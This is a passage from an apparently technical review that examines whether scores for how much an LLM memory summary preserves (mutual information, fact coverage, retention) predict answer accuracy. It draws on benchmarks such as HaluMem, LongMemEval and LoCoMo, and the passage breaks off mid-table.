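Here $m_{ij}$ is the $j$-th summary of text $x_i$. The numerator is the probability that a model would write this summary after reading $x_i$, and the denominator is the average probability of the same summary over all $N$ texts. The estimate is high when a summary is much more probable given its source than given the other texts. Very small models can assign high probabilities to nonsense, so the researchers mostly took the probabilities from a different model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

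The estimate can't exceed $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of texts in the denominator's average. That average includes the right text, so it is at least $1/N$ of the numerator, and the ratio is at most $N$. With 20 texts, the number used for three of the five datasets, the maximum is 4.3 bits. With 100 it is 6.6 bits.

Suppose only one of 20 conversations is about a trip to Lisbon. The summary "The user is planning a trip to Lisbon with her sister" is far more probable given that conversation than given any other, so it scores close to the maximum of 4.3 bits. Adding the budget, the date and the shellfish allergy would make the summary much more useful but could barely raise its score. A vaguer summary, "The user is planning a holiday", might be equally probable given four of the conversations, and would score 2.3 bits. The estimate can therefore distinguish specific summaries from vague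 ones, but it can't show whether a specific summary is complete.

Adding texts raises the ceiling slowly, by one bit for each doubling of $N$. Ten independent details of four bits each come to 40 bits, so measuring all of them would take about a trillion texts. He and colleagues describe the estimator as unbiased, but it can't be when the true mutual information is above the ceiling.

In the researchers' own results, the largest Qwen and Gemma compressors reached the score's ceiling on LongHealth, a set of 20 synthetic patient records. On FinanceBench, a set of company filings, compressors with 3 billion parameters reached it, so the score could not measure any improvement in larger ones. The researchers saw this mostly where the source texts were very different from each other, as conversations with different users are likely to be.

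In one error from the LongHealth test, the question was which cardiac intervention a patient, Mr. Fisher, had in May 1995. The summary described his urinary infections and his treatment in March 2020, but didn't mention his heart. It is easy to distinguish from a summary of another patient's record, so it should score near the maximum, but it is useless for answering the question. Summaries like this one, with no relevant information, made up a third of the compressors' errors. Another 36 percent contained a wrong answer, and the rest left out necessary details.

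### What the correlation of −0.84 measures

The headline correlation, −0.84 ($R^2 = 0.71$), is between mutual information and perplexity on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the reference answer after reading the summary, so the negative sign means that the model tended to predict the answer better from more informative summaries. The paper's introduction gives the same figure for information per token and performance in general, but the plotted quantities are total mutual information and perplexity, neither of which is the share of questions answered correctly.

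The questions were also an easy test of a summary. GPT-4o-mini wrote them from each page using templates such as "What is [topic] and why is it important?" Any summary specific enough to identify the page will probably help answer a question like that. A question about one price or one rejected option would be a much harder test, and memory summaries tend to lose such details.

All the summaries in this analysis came from Llama models of three sizes. Larger models write more specific and better summaries, so model size could produce most of the correlation. He and colleagues also fit a regression to find which features of a system predict correct answers on LongHealth and FinanceBench. They included the compressor's family, the sizes of both models and the lengths of the texts, but not mutual information. The regression therefore doesn't show whether a developer who already knows which model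 wrote the summary would learn anything more from the score.

The comparison between model families is also inconclusive. On LongHealth, Qwen compressors had higher mutual information than Llama compressors and gave better answers. But the probabilities for each family's summaries came from a model in the other family. In a separate check, changing the model that supplied the probabilities shifted the whole mutual information curve up or down by a fixed amount. Such a shift wouldn't change the upward trend with size, but it could explain the gap in mutual information between families.

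The evidence on answer accuracy concerns information per token, which the researchers plotted against the error rate and fitted with three-parameter curves. Each curve seems to rest on only three compressor sizes, so a good fit means little. Much of the variation in this measure also reflects summary length. A Qwen compressor with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as one with 1.5 billion, but its summaries were 4.6 times shorter, so the total information rose by only about a fifth. When the researchers told compressors to write three, six or nine sentences, the length changed while accuracy and total information hardly did, so bits per token must have changed a lot with little effect on the answers.

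The bigger difficulty in applying these results to memory is that most of the compressors could see the question. On LongHealth, FinanceBench and QASPER (questions about scientific papers), they were told to keep only what was needed to answer it. The estimated quantity is therefore $I(X;M\mid Q)$, the information kept by a writer who knows the question. Most of what such a writer keeps is relevant, so keeping more of it should help. This reasoning doesn't apply to a memory writer, who doesn't know the question in advance. The FineWeb compressors ran both with and without the question, and He and colleagues don't specify which version produced the correlation.

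In their one test of memory, they sampled 1,000 real conversations from the WildChat dataset, grouped them in tens to make 100 artificial users, and had compressors summarize the chats without knowing what question would follow. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new question for each user that would benefit from the earlier chats. Larger compressors again gave lower perplexity, but by at most 1.14-fold compared with the smallest models. The researchers don't report mutual information for this dataset, so the test doesn't show whether that score goes with better answers.

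The study is good evidence that better models write more specific summaries, and that better summaries lead to much more accurate answers. On LongHealth, moving from the smallest Qwen compressor to the 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 60 percent, while enlarging the predictor from 70 to 405 billion parameters raised it by at most 12 percent. The study is weak evidence that a developer could use mutual information to choose between two memory summaries.

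### Recorded facts and correct answers

Chen and colleagues' HaluMem benchmark allows a more direct comparison because it measures both what a system stored and how well it answered. It comes in two versions with the same users, facts and questions. The Medium version has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. The Long version adds unrelated exchanges, such as maths problems and general-knowledge questions, to bring each user's total to about a million. Five systems have both a storage score and an answer score.

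| System | Facts recorded, Medium | Correct answers, Medium | Facts recorded, Long | Correct answers, Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 67.2% | 81.9% | 64.4% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 54.7% | 2.2% | 32.4% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 53.0% | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 54.1% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 35.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |

The rank correlation between facts recorded and correct answers, which is 1 if both put the systems in the same order, works out at 0.9 in each version. This is high, but five systems are very few. If the two orders had nothing to do with each other, a correlation of at least 0.9 would still turn up about once in 24 tries. Mem0 and Mem0-Graph are also two versions of one system. (Several of HaluMem's authors helped to develop MemOS, which comes out on top.)

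The agreement in the Medium version comes from the top and bottom systems. MemOS recorded by far the most facts and answered the most questions correctly, while Memobase did worst on both. The other three systems recorded between 41.5 and 43.3 percent of the facts and correctly answered between 53.0 and 54.7 percent of the questions. With 3,467 questions, sampling error alone is about 1.7 points either way, so neither score can reliably rank these three.

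Mem0-Graph kept only 2 percent of the facts in the Long version but still answered 32 percent of the questions correctly. In both versions, a straight line fitted to the five systems' scores puts accuracy at about 30 percent for an empty memory. Much of this accuracy probably comes from the abstention questions (24 percent of the total), which a system can get right with an empty memory. Another 22 percent of the questions contain a false premise that the system should correct, and systems did relatively well on those too.

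Weighting the facts by importance does not change the ranking of the five systems, so this comparison provides no evidence on whether the weights improve prediction.

The accuracy of the stored entries is a much worse guide to correct answers than their number. Among entries that corresponded to a fact on the list, the share that were accurate has a rank correlation of −0.7 with correct answers in both versions. This is probably because systems such as Memobase make few mistakes but leave out a lot, and in this group of systems omissions do more harm to the answers than mistakes do.

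### A second table that is not quite independent

*Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to test ProMem, a system that checks its own memories. ProMem first writes a draft, then separately extracts events from the conversation and adds any the draft missed. It checks each entry against the conversation, corrects or removes false statements, and attaches details such as times and places to the relevant events.

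Their results table gives scores for recorded facts and for answers for nine configurations of six systems, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.85. The figures for Mem0, Memobase, MemOS and Supermemory match those of Chen and colleagues, so this isn't fresh confirmation. Four of the other five configurations are versions of one system, LightMem, with different amounts of compression. The correlation within those four is −0.6, but this means little because their scores for recorded facts are within 3 points of each other and their answer scores within 1. The table therefore doesn't support using the score for recorded facts to choose between versions of the same system.

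One figure in the table also seems to be wrong. The table lists 84.8 percent as the share of facts that MemOS recorded, but in the original results that is the weighted score. The unweighted score is 74.1 percent, which also fits MemOS's combined score in the table. Correcting this lowers the overall correlation only slightly, to 0.83, but changes the order at the top. ProMem recorded more facts than MemOS (81 percent against 74) but answered fewer questions correctly (63 percent against 67).

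Yang and colleagues also put ProMem's memories into MemOS, keeping the MemOS machinery for managing and retrieving them. Accuracy rose from 67.2 percent with the original memories to 68.5 percent. This suggests that ProMem's memories were at least as good as those of MemOS, and that ProMem's lower score came from other parts of its system. But ProMem's 7-point advantage in recorded facts improved answer accuracy by only about 1 point.

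The researchers also removed ProMem's components one at a time:

| Version of ProMem | Facts recorded | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81.4% | 63.4% |
| Without relations between events | 81.2% | 61.1% |
| Without attached details | 80.9% | 57.8% |
| Without checking entries against the dialogue | 80.8% | 60.4% |
| Without the search for missed events | 69.5% | 58.5% |
| Single-pass extraction | 54.0% | 50.6% |

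Leaving out the search for missed events lowered the share of recorded facts by 12 points and accuracy by 5, as one would expect if the score predicts usefulness. Leaving out the attached details lowered accuracy more, by almost 6 points, but lowered the share of recorded facts by only half a point. The judge apparently still counted an event as recorded when its time, place or participants were no longer attached to it. A developer who looked only at the preservation score would have concluded that attaching details wasted computation.

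The original conversation contains every fact, so it is a useful baseline. In a preliminary test on HaluMem, simple retrieval from the original dialogue answered 74 percent of questions correctly, more than any memory system in either table. Storing single-pass extracts instead cut accuracy to 51 percent. Mem0 also did much worse than the original text on LongMemEval. However, ProMem did better than simple retrieval from the original text on both LongMemEval and LoCoMo. So losing facts can lower accuracy, but the memory that keeps the most facts doesn't always give the best answers.

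### The same system recording more or less

Systems differ in many ways besides how much they record, so comparing one system's results when it records more and when it records less is more informative than comparing different systems. HaluMem allows this because its two versions differ only in the amount of irrelevant conversation.

| System | Change in facts recorded, Medium to Long | Change in correct answers |
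|---|---|---|
| Mem0-Graph | −41.0 points | −22.2 points |
| Mem0 | −39.7 points | −24.9 points |
| Memobase | −8.4 points | −1.7 points |
| MemOS | +7.8 points | −2.8 points |
| Supermemory | +11.5 points | −0.3 points |

The two large losses of facts came with large drops in accuracy. The two gains in facts did not improve accuracy, which fell slightly for MemOS. One would expect this pattern from the data-processing inequality.

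Retrieval probably explains why recording a few more of the right facts didn't help, since the retriever had to find them among three times as many entries. Supermemory stored about 77,000 entries in the Long version, up from 23,000, and the share of all its entries that were accurate fell from 61 to 30 percent. The answering model still received only about 20 entries for each question.

Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Construction*, found a similar decline when they joined LongMemEval sessions, which average about 2,100 tokens, into longer ones before giving them to Mem0. As they joined more sessions, Mem0 wrote fewer entries and less text overall, lost more of the evidence for the questions, and gave fewer correct answers. The test can't establish how much the lost evidence reduced accuracy, because longer sessions could also have made the surviving entries vaguer or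 harder to find.

### Retention when space is limited

The comparisons so far put no common limit on how much a system may store. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) set a limit, normally 200 entries, and deleted the oldest entries when the memory was full. Its benchmark, PerMem-Bench, has 20 simulated users who each use an assistant for several purposes, some of them long projects and others one-off requests. A conversation about travel may be part of a long project for one user, such as planning a honeymoon, and idle curiosity for another.

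The preservation score here is a retention rate. Each reference fact has a period during which the system should remember it, for example until the project ends, and the score is the share of that period the fact spends in memory. A fact needed for ten sessions but deleted after six scores 0.6. When the researchers checked whether a fact was in memory, they also tested whether the system could retrieve it and answer a question about it.

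They then compared ordinary storage with a version that stored entries only from sessions labelled in advance as part of long projects. This improved retention, retrieval and answers for all three memory systems tested. In tests with Mem0, retention improved more with room for 100 or 200 entries than with room for 500, as one would expect if the filtering helps by saving space.

This result gives only limited support to preservation scores, because the score depends on knowing what will be needed. One-off sessions contain no reference facts and lead to no questions, so ignoring them can't lower any of the three measures. Each reference fact also has its own question, written to be answerable only if the memory contains that fact. Retention and correct answers were therefore almost certain to rise together.

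A source coverage score computed after each session would have led to the opposite conclusion. The version with advance knowledge stores nothing from a one-off session, so its coverage of that session is zero. Ordinary storage would score higher on that session, even though it used space the system needed for the long projects.

Without advance knowledge, a system has to guess which sessions will matter, and guessing worked badly. Two of the three methods that In and colleagues tried did worse than storing something from every session. One of these had a model judge each session in isolation, and the smaller of the two models tested rejected 46 percent of the sessions worth storing. The third method kept a running record of the user's projects and identified the right sessions much more often, but it did only slightly better than ordinary storage. It also failed when a user's habits changed,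 because it kept assigning new sessions to projects that had ended.

### Evidence that reaches the reader

A score is a much better predictor if it measures what the reader receives instead of what the writer stored. Cai and colleagues built Threader, a system that keeps the original conversation, divides it into segments by topic, and retrieves the most relevant segments for each question. They removed parts of its search method and recorded answer accuracy and the share of questions for which it retrieved all the evidence.

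For twelve versions of the search method, the rank correlation between these two measures is 0.98, whether the system retrieved five segments or twelve. The values agree closely too. The complete method with five segments and a much cruder method with twelve each found all the evidence for 82.6 percent of questions, and their accuracies were 82.6 and 84.0 percent, respectively.

All of these versions store the whole conversation, so any measure of what the memory preserves would be 100 percent for each of them, but accuracy ranged from 62 to 91 percent. The score that predicts accuracy so well is a form of evidence recall, so it isn't available when the memory is written. The test also used the same reader throughout, which removes another source of variation.

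The choice of answering model can have a large effect on accuracy. In the same study, Cai and colleagues ran several memory systems with two answering models, GPT-5-nano and the stronger GPT-5-mini, while GPT-4.1-mini wrote the memories in both cases. On LongMemEval, the stronger answering model raised A-MEM's accuracy from 47 to 67 percent but Mem0's only from 55 to 57 percent, so A-MEM went from trailing Mem0 to leading it. A score for the stored memories would be the same in both tests, so it couldn't predict both rankings.

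This may be because A-MEM keeps nearly all of the original text, which a stronger reader can use better. The pattern was similar for questions about users' preferences. With the weaker reader, Threader got 63 percent of them right despite having the whole conversation, while MemOS and EverMemOS, which both rewrite conversations, got 100 and 90 percent. With the stronger reader, Threader reached 97 percent. These percentages are rough because LongMemEval has only 30 such questions, but they suggest that a summary can help by doing some of the reader's work in advance, a benefit that a count of preserved facts does not measure.

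### Why the scores might rise together anyway

A correlation across systems can also arise because a stronger language model improves both scores, recording more facts in the memory and making fewer mistakes when answering from it. When Yang and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for both jobs, Mem0 recorded 31 percent of the facts and answered 38 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 43 and 53 percent in the main results. With the small model, ProMem recorded 43 percent of the facts, the same as Mem0 in the main results, but answered 49 percent of the questions correctly, compared with Mem0's 53 percent.

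This matters because a developer usually has one model and wants to know how it should write. Suppose a strong and a weak model each write a broad summary, which mentions as many facts as possible, and a selective one, which concentrates on facts that users are likely to need. These are invented scores:

| Writer and summary | Coverage | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, broad | 80% | 70% |
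| Strong model, selective | 70% | 75% |
| Weak model, broad | 50% | 40% |
| Weak model, selective | 40% | 45% |

For each model, the summary with higher coverage gives worse answers, even though the ordinary correlation between coverage and answer quality across the four rows is 0.88. A developer who chose by coverage would pick the better model but use it in the way that gives worse answers.

The comparisons of memory systems provide little evidence about this second choice, because they mostly compare complete products that differ in their prompts, storage and retrievers as well as in how much they record. Where only the writing method changed, as in the tests with parts of ProMem removed, the preservation score detected the loss of whole events but not the loss of their details.

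Besides sharing its facts with the test questions, HaluMem's preservation score has the advantage that its list of facts leaves out the unrelated exchanges, which make up about 84 percent of the Long version. A developer with real conversations wouldn't know which exchanges were unrelated. A model asked to extract facts from the whole text would list the solutions to maths problems and the answers to general-knowledge questions along with the user's job and health. Against that list, a writer that stored everything would score well for coverage and one that recorded only what concerned the user would score badly, even though the second would probably give better answers to HaluMem's questions. The correlation of 0.9 therefore depends on a list that already excludes most of what the questions would never ask about.

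## Controlled experiments on what the memory writer drops

Some researchers have tried to separate the writer's effect from the retriever's or the model's by holding most of a system fixed and varying only how the writer chooses what to keep, or only how the retriever searches for it. Their results seem to conflict. One group found that most systems lost more accuracy at writing than at retrieval, while another concluded that retrieval matters far more.

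### Choosing what to keep by guessing the questions

The best evidence that writing matters comes from *WhenLoss*, which separates loss at writing from loss at retrieval by comparing answers based on the original evidence, on the whole memory and on the retrieved entries. To check this method, Yu and colleagues damaged one stage at a time. Deleting a quarter or half of the stored entries mainly increased the loss at writing, and replacing the best search results with poor ones mainly increased the loss at retrieval.

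With 5,000 tokens of memory, four of the six existing methods they tested clearly lost more at writing. The researchers then tried to reduce that loss with a method of their own, Expected Predictive Compression (EPC). In principle, EPC looks for the memory $m$, within the token budget, that minimises

$$\sum_{q} w(q)\, \mathcal{L}\big(A(x,q),\, A(m,q)\big).$$

Here $x$ is one session, $q$ is a question the user might ask later, and $w(q)$ is how likely that question is. $A(x,q)$ and $A(m,q)$ are the reader's answers from the session and from the memory $m$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much worse the answer from the memory is. The formula gives the average loss on later answers, using guessed questions in place of the real ones.

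The actual procedure only approximates this. A model reads a session and writes five questions that the user might ask about it later. It then finds the shortest evidence that would answer each one. After merging passages that overlap, the system scores each passage $e$ as

$$u(e) = \text{coverage}(e) + 0.5\,\text{specificity}(e) - 0.3\,\text{redundancy}(e)$$

and keeps taking the highest-scoring passage until it runs out of space. "Coverage" here is the number of guessed questions that the passage helps to answer, not source coverage. Specificity rewards names, dates and numbers, and redundancy penalises overlap with passages already chosen. Each stored entry contains a guessed question, the evidence for it and a note of where in the conversation it came from.

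In one example from the benchmark, the user said they planned to move to Seattle around mid-March. An ordinary summary, written by the same model, recorded that the user had discussed relocation plans but left out the date. EPC had predicted the question "When is the user relocating?" and kept the date. In another example, the user had dropped an advanced Python course. The ordinary summary said that the user was taking programming courses, so the reader wrongly answered that the user was still taking the Python course.

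The instructions for the ordinary summary explicitly asked for dates and negations, but that wasn't enough to preserve them. Limited space was probably part of the problem, since 5,000 tokens for about 50 sessions leaves roughly 100 tokens per session.

The next table gives the share of correct answers when the readers had the whole memory. With the original evidence they scored 0.53.

| Memory size in tokens | Ordinary summary | EPC | Difference |
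|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 20,000 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

How the writer chose what to keep therefore mattered a lot at 2,000 tokens and hardly at all at 20,000, even though 20,000 tokens is only a sixth of the average history. The loss from choosing by salience peaked at an intermediate memory size in the invented example with 25 facts, but here it fell with every increase in size.

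At 5,000 tokens, EPC led by 15 points in evidence recall (70 percent against 55) but by only 5 points in accuracy. A much larger gain in accuracy was unlikely, because the readers answered only about half the questions correctly even when given all the evidence.

### How much the guessed questions contribute

EPC calls the model twice for each session and the ordinary summary calls it once, so some of the gain could come from the extra work. Yu and colleagues therefore added a version that writes an ordinary summary and then revises it to be more specific, with the session still available. With GPT-5.2 as the reader, the ordinary summary scored 0.46, the revised one 0.48 and EPC 0.51, so guessing questions accounted for about 3 of the 5 points. Those 3 points are only 15 questions out of 500, and the paper's significance test compares EPC with the unrevised summary, not the revised one. EPC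 also beat the revised summary with the other two readers, but these results aren't independent because all three readers answered the same questions from the same memories.

The content of the questions seems to matter. When the researchers removed the guessing step, EPC lost all of its advantage, and random questions restored only 1 point of it. Ten questions per session worked no better than five.

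They also measured how closely the best-matching guessed question resembled the actual benchmark question. EPC's advantage was 10 points on the half of the questions with closer matches and 4 points on the other half. These average to 7 points, but the overall advantage was 5. Rounding wouldn't normally explain that gap, so the sizes are approximate. A bad guess can still help, probably because any specific question about a session makes the writer record details instead of topics. The larger gain depends on predicting what the user will ask, which is probably easier on LongMemEval, with its focus on personal facts, than in real use.

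The stored questions may also help the reader see what each piece of evidence is about. The experiments don't separate that benefit from the benefit of keeping better evidence.

The results are harder to interpret because the scoring rule required an answer to contain the reference answer word for word. Yu and colleagues call this a standard metric for LongMemEval, but Wu and colleagues chose a model judge for the benchmark because correct answers can take many forms. For open-ended questions, the reference describes a good answer, and hardly any real answer would contain that description verbatim. The rule may also favour EPC, which has instructions to keep exact names and dates, over a summary that expresses the same fact in other words.

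The systems ranked in the same order on word overlap, a less strict measure. EPC scored 0.62 on it and the original evidence scored 0.63, so some of EPC's remaining loss under the strict rule may come from differences in wording.

The researchers rebuilt three of the systems, MemWalker, ReadAgent and MemoryBank, from published descriptions, so their low scores (0.35, 0.43 and 0.30) are weak evidence about the original systems. The comparison between EPC and the ordinary summary doesn't have this problem, although the researchers wrote the instructions for both.

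A smaller test on LoCoMo suggests that higher source coverage does not always make a memory more useful. The conversations averaged about 9,000 tokens, and the memory could hold 2,000. Readers scored 0.55 with EPC's summary and 0.51 with the ordinary one, but only 0.46 with the entire original conversation, which would get full marks on any measure of preservation. They scored 0.61 with just the relevant evidence, so the irrelevant text seems to have lowered their score by 15 points. Both summaries removed enough of it to more than make up for the facts they lost.

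### Evidence that looked unimportant at the time

An ordinary summary keeps whatever seems important when the writer reads the session, which works only if the same things matter later. *MemSIF* (Luo, Xu and Yang, 2026) measured how often they do, using the evidence that LoCoMo's annotators had marked for each question.

GPT-4o rated every piece of evidence twice on a scale from 1 to 3. To rate write-time salience, meaning whether a remark was worth storing, it received the remark and the two before it, but not the later question. To rate usefulness, it received the same text and the question, but not the correct answer. Luo and colleagues counted a remark as low in salience if it scored 1 or 2 for salience, and as critical if it scored 3 for usefulness.

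The benchmark has 2,229 question-evidence pairs, and GPT-4o rated the evidence as critical in 1,035 of them. In 430 of those 1,035 (42 percent), the evidence was a remark with low salience, meaning it had not seemed clearly worth storing. Of the benchmark's 1,540 questions, 970 had at least one critical piece of evidence, and 424 depended on at least one critical piece with low salience. Those 424 are 44 percent of the 970 and 28 percent of all questions.

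The researchers conclude that salience is an unreliable guide to later usefulness. Their figures show that a memory writer that kept only what seemed clearly important would lose a lot of critical evidence. But the figures don't show how well salience predicts usefulness, because GPT-4o rated only the remarks that were evidence for some question. We would also need to know what share of all remarks would get the top salience score. If it were 10 percent, keeping only those remarks would save 58 percent of the critical evidence, nearly six times as much as keeping the same number at random. If it were 58 percent, choosing by salience would be no better than chance.

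The test may also underestimate what a memory writer can do, because a real writer usually sees a whole session, which can make the importance of a remark much clearer than two preceding lines do. The usefulness ratings are also questionable, since GPT-4o found no critical evidence for 570 questions that all have annotated evidence. LoCoMo has so many questions per conversation that it also covers minor details real users may ask about less often.

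Results from Luo and colleagues' own memory system suggest that the problem is real but moderate. One part of the system extracts stable facts, such as preferences, as it reads a conversation. Another goes back to the stored conversation when those facts can't answer a question, and saves details that keep proving useful. Using a small model, Qwen3-4B, the researchers compared three versions of the system on all the questions and on the 424 that depend on low-salience evidence.

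| Version | All questions | Questions with low-salience evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only facts chosen at write time | 67.4% | 74.5% |
| Also searches the conversation after a question | 73.1% | 81.3% |
| Also saves details that recur | 75.6% | 85.7% |

The version limited to facts chosen at write time did better on the second set of questions than on the whole benchmark, although it should have done badly on them if low salience were the main reason for wrong answers. It did better partly because almost two thirds of these questions need only one piece of evidence, which makes them easier. The gain from rereading the conversation is a fairer comparison. The full system gained 11 points on these questions and 8 on all questions, so access to the original helped more, but not much more, where the evidence had looked unimportant.

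### Wrong conclusions without their sources

A summary can also do damage by preserving a mistake from the conversation while dropping the information needed to correct it. Kwon (2026) studied this in *Reclaim Evaluation*, using simple problems with one right answer. In a typical problem, someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, for a total of $46. The conversation includes a false note that the pens come to $27, and the model gives the total as $55.

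A short memory is then passed to a new session, where the user points out that the pens subtotal is wrong without giving the right figure. The model can recalculate if the memory contains the quantities and prices, but it cannot if the memory contains only "the total is $55".

In the arithmetic problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the much stronger Grok 4.3 both got the right total 0 percent of the time from memories that kept only the conclusion, and 99 to 100 percent of the time from memories that kept the quantities and prices. Adding irrelevant text to the conclusion-only memories until they were at least as long as the others made no difference.

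An empty memory was better than one that kept the wrong conclusion. Both models declined to answer every time when the memory was empty, but when it kept the wrong conclusion, Llama gave a wrong total in 17 percent of cases and Grok in 57 percent. Every wrong total from Grok was the figure in the memory.

Of the eight models Kwon tested, four gave more wrong answers with the bad memory than with the empty one. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer with either memory when allowed to. When Kwon required a number in the answer field, as many software tools do, GPT-5.4 repeated the wrong total 72 percent of the time, Claude Opus 85 percent and Claude Sonnet 100 percent. With the empty memory, the same requirement also led to wrong numbers, but never that total.

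Preservation scores that count omissions can't detect this harm. Suppose a scorer lists six facts from the conversation: the two quantities, the two prices, the $27 subtotal and the $55 total. In the weighted score below, the total has a weight of 6, because it looks like the main point, and the other facts have a weight of 1 each. Evidence recall counts the four facts needed to work out the right total.

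| Memory | Coverage, equal weights | Coverage, weighted | Evidence recall | Effect on the later answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0/6 | 0/11 | 0/4 | Model declines |
| "The total is $55" | 1/6 | 6/11 | 0/4 | Model declines or repeats the error |
| Quantities and prices | 4/6 | 4/11 | 4/4 | Model can correct the error |

Both coverage scores rank the harmful memory above the empty one, and the weighted score also ranks it above the memory that allows a correction. A faithfulness check wouldn't help, because the $55 total does appear in the conversation. Evidence recall ranks the best memory first but gives the harmful and empty memories the same low score.

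Answer accuracy has the same problem if it scores both refusals and wrong answers as zero. A score that gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer would separate them. With Grok, the empty memory would then score 0, and the memory with the wrong total would score −0.57.

These results apply when the stored conclusion is wrong and the user has noticed, so they don't show that empty memories are better in general. If 95 percent of the conclusions in a memory are right, keeping them will usually help far more than it hurts. Kwon also constructed the memories as templates that contained or omitted particular facts, and the effect was weaker when models made their own mistakes than when the mistakes were planted in the memory.

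Keeping the source is also practical only when the source is short. A dozen prices fit in a memory summary, but a long discussion that ended in a decision may not. Some facts, such as a shellfish allergy, don't come from a calculation at all. Even for the arithmetic problems, a simple instruction to keep the source worked less well than the templates. With that instruction, the later model recovered the right answer 49 to 88 percent of the time when weaker models wrote the memory, and 100 percent of the time when a frontier model did.

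### Experiments in which retrieval matters more

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, varied both how memories were written and how they were retrieved. They stored LoCoMo conversations as raw three-turn pieces, as extracted facts, or as one summary per session. They searched each memory in three ways: by similarity of meaning, by shared keywords, and by combining the two and having a model choose the best results. The reader, GPT-5-mini, always received five entries. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

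| Stored as | Similarity search | Keyword search | Combined search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pieces | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

Averaged over the three kinds of memory, accuracy ranged from 57 percent with keyword search to 77 percent with combined search. Yuan and colleagues compare this 20-point difference with 3 to 8 points for writing and conclude that retrieval is the dominant factor.

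The paper's own table doesn't quite support the smaller figure. The best and worst ways of writing memories differ by about 8 points with similarity search or combined search, and by 13 with keyword search. More importantly, the 20-point difference depends almost entirely on including keyword search, which did badly with every kind of memory. A developer who already uses similarity search would gain 3 to 5 points by switching to combined search, but 8 by storing raw text instead of summaries. The size of each effect depends on how bad the worst option is. In *WhenLoss*, where the worst option was to discard all but the latest text, the way of writing changed accuracy by 27 points.

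The paper also reports that most wrong answers were retrieval failures, but this category includes cases where the memory never contained the necessary detail. With combined search, these failures affected 11 percent of questions for raw pieces, 15 percent for facts and 18 percent for summaries. The retriever was the same each time, so the increase may well come from details that the memory writer dropped, although summaries could also be harder to search. The paper acknowledges that it did not separately measure how much detail was lost at the writing stage.

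Zhou and colleagues compared six memory systems with direct search of the original conversations and separated out the effect of the search model. On LongMemEval-S, the best memory system, LightMem, scored 64 percent and the best search of the original text scored 78 percent. The choice of search model accounted for most of this gap. Searching the original text with the same older model that LightMem uses scored 63 percent.

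They then bypassed retrieval on BEAM by giving the reader every memory entry that came from the messages containing the evidence. When given the original messages instead, the reader scored 77.7 percent. MemoryBank and A-Mem, which keep most of the original wording, did about as well, at 79.5 and 78.8 percent. The four systems that mostly store rewritten facts did worse: LightMem scored 68.5 percent, SimpleMem 62.1, Mem0 59.1 and HyperMem 55.0. The last three scored more than 15 points below the original messages, even with retrieval bypassed.

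The loss was very uneven. These are the results for Mem0:

| Type of question | Original messages | Mem0 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Following the user's instructions | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Following the user's preferences | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| Temporal reasoning | 61.2% | 28.8% |
| Updated facts | 72.5% | 32.5% |

An extracted fact usually conveys the user's preferences, but it is much less likely to preserve when something happened or what it replaced. A single preservation score would average over these differences, so it would understate how useful the memory is for some purposes and overstate it for others.

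Some of the apparent loss may have come from irrelevant entries distracting the reader rather than from omission. HyperMem's entries can draw on a whole session, so the test gave the reader every entry from any session with relevant evidence, including many about other subjects.

Practical retrieval also scored well below perfect retrieval, in which the model receives the right entries. The gap was 21 to 22 points for MemoryBank and A-Mem even with the best practical search, and it was similar for the original conversations. This loss can reverse a ranking based on preservation. Storing only the user's messages, without the assistant's replies, lowered accuracy with perfect retrieval from 77.7 to 73.3 percent. But with practical retrieval, the smaller store at its best setting gave better answers than the complete one, presumably because the right messages were easier to find.

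### What extracted facts are good for

Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they introduced LongMemEval. They used the version with 500 sessions per history and varied what the system stored: whole sessions, single exchanges between the user and the assistant, summaries, or facts about the user. Replacing the original text with summaries or facts made answers worse overall, which they attribute to lost information. But on questions that combine several sessions, facts gave better answers than the original text.

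Their explanation is that extraction puts the same kind of information from every session into a short, uniform format. If a user mentions four purchases in four long conversations, four lines about purchases are easier to find and add up than four passages on different subjects. A question about the total depends more on having every purchase than on the details of each one.

Zhou and colleagues didn't find this advantage. For questions that combine sessions, the best search of the original text scored 74 percent on LongMemEval-S, and the best memory system scored 69 percent. On BEAM, searching the original text led by 10 points. They used histories about a tenth as long as those in the earlier experiment, which made scattered evidence easier to find. They also used newer search models and compared complete memory systems instead of changing only the format of what one system stored.

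Extracted facts can also help when they supplement the original text instead of replacing it. Wu and colleagues attached the facts to the original text for the retriever to search, but gave the reader only the original. On average, the retriever found 9.4 percent more of the evidence, and accuracy rose by 5.4 percent. A preservation score for those facts would be a poor guide to how well such a system works, because the text the reader sees still contains any detail the facts omit.

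Memory systems did have an advantage on questions that the conversation doesn't answer. The best memory system recognised 77 percent of these in LongMemEval-S, compared with 70 percent for the best search of the original text, a difference of only two questions. On BEAM the scores were 76 and 61 percent. Models with an empty memory behaved similarly in Kwon's experiment. A model given less text has less to build a wrong answer from, so it declines to answer more often.

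### Why the studies disagree about writing

The four studies differ in how much the memory could hold, which readers they used and how they graded answers.

| Study | Limit on stored text | Text given to the reader | Main readers | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
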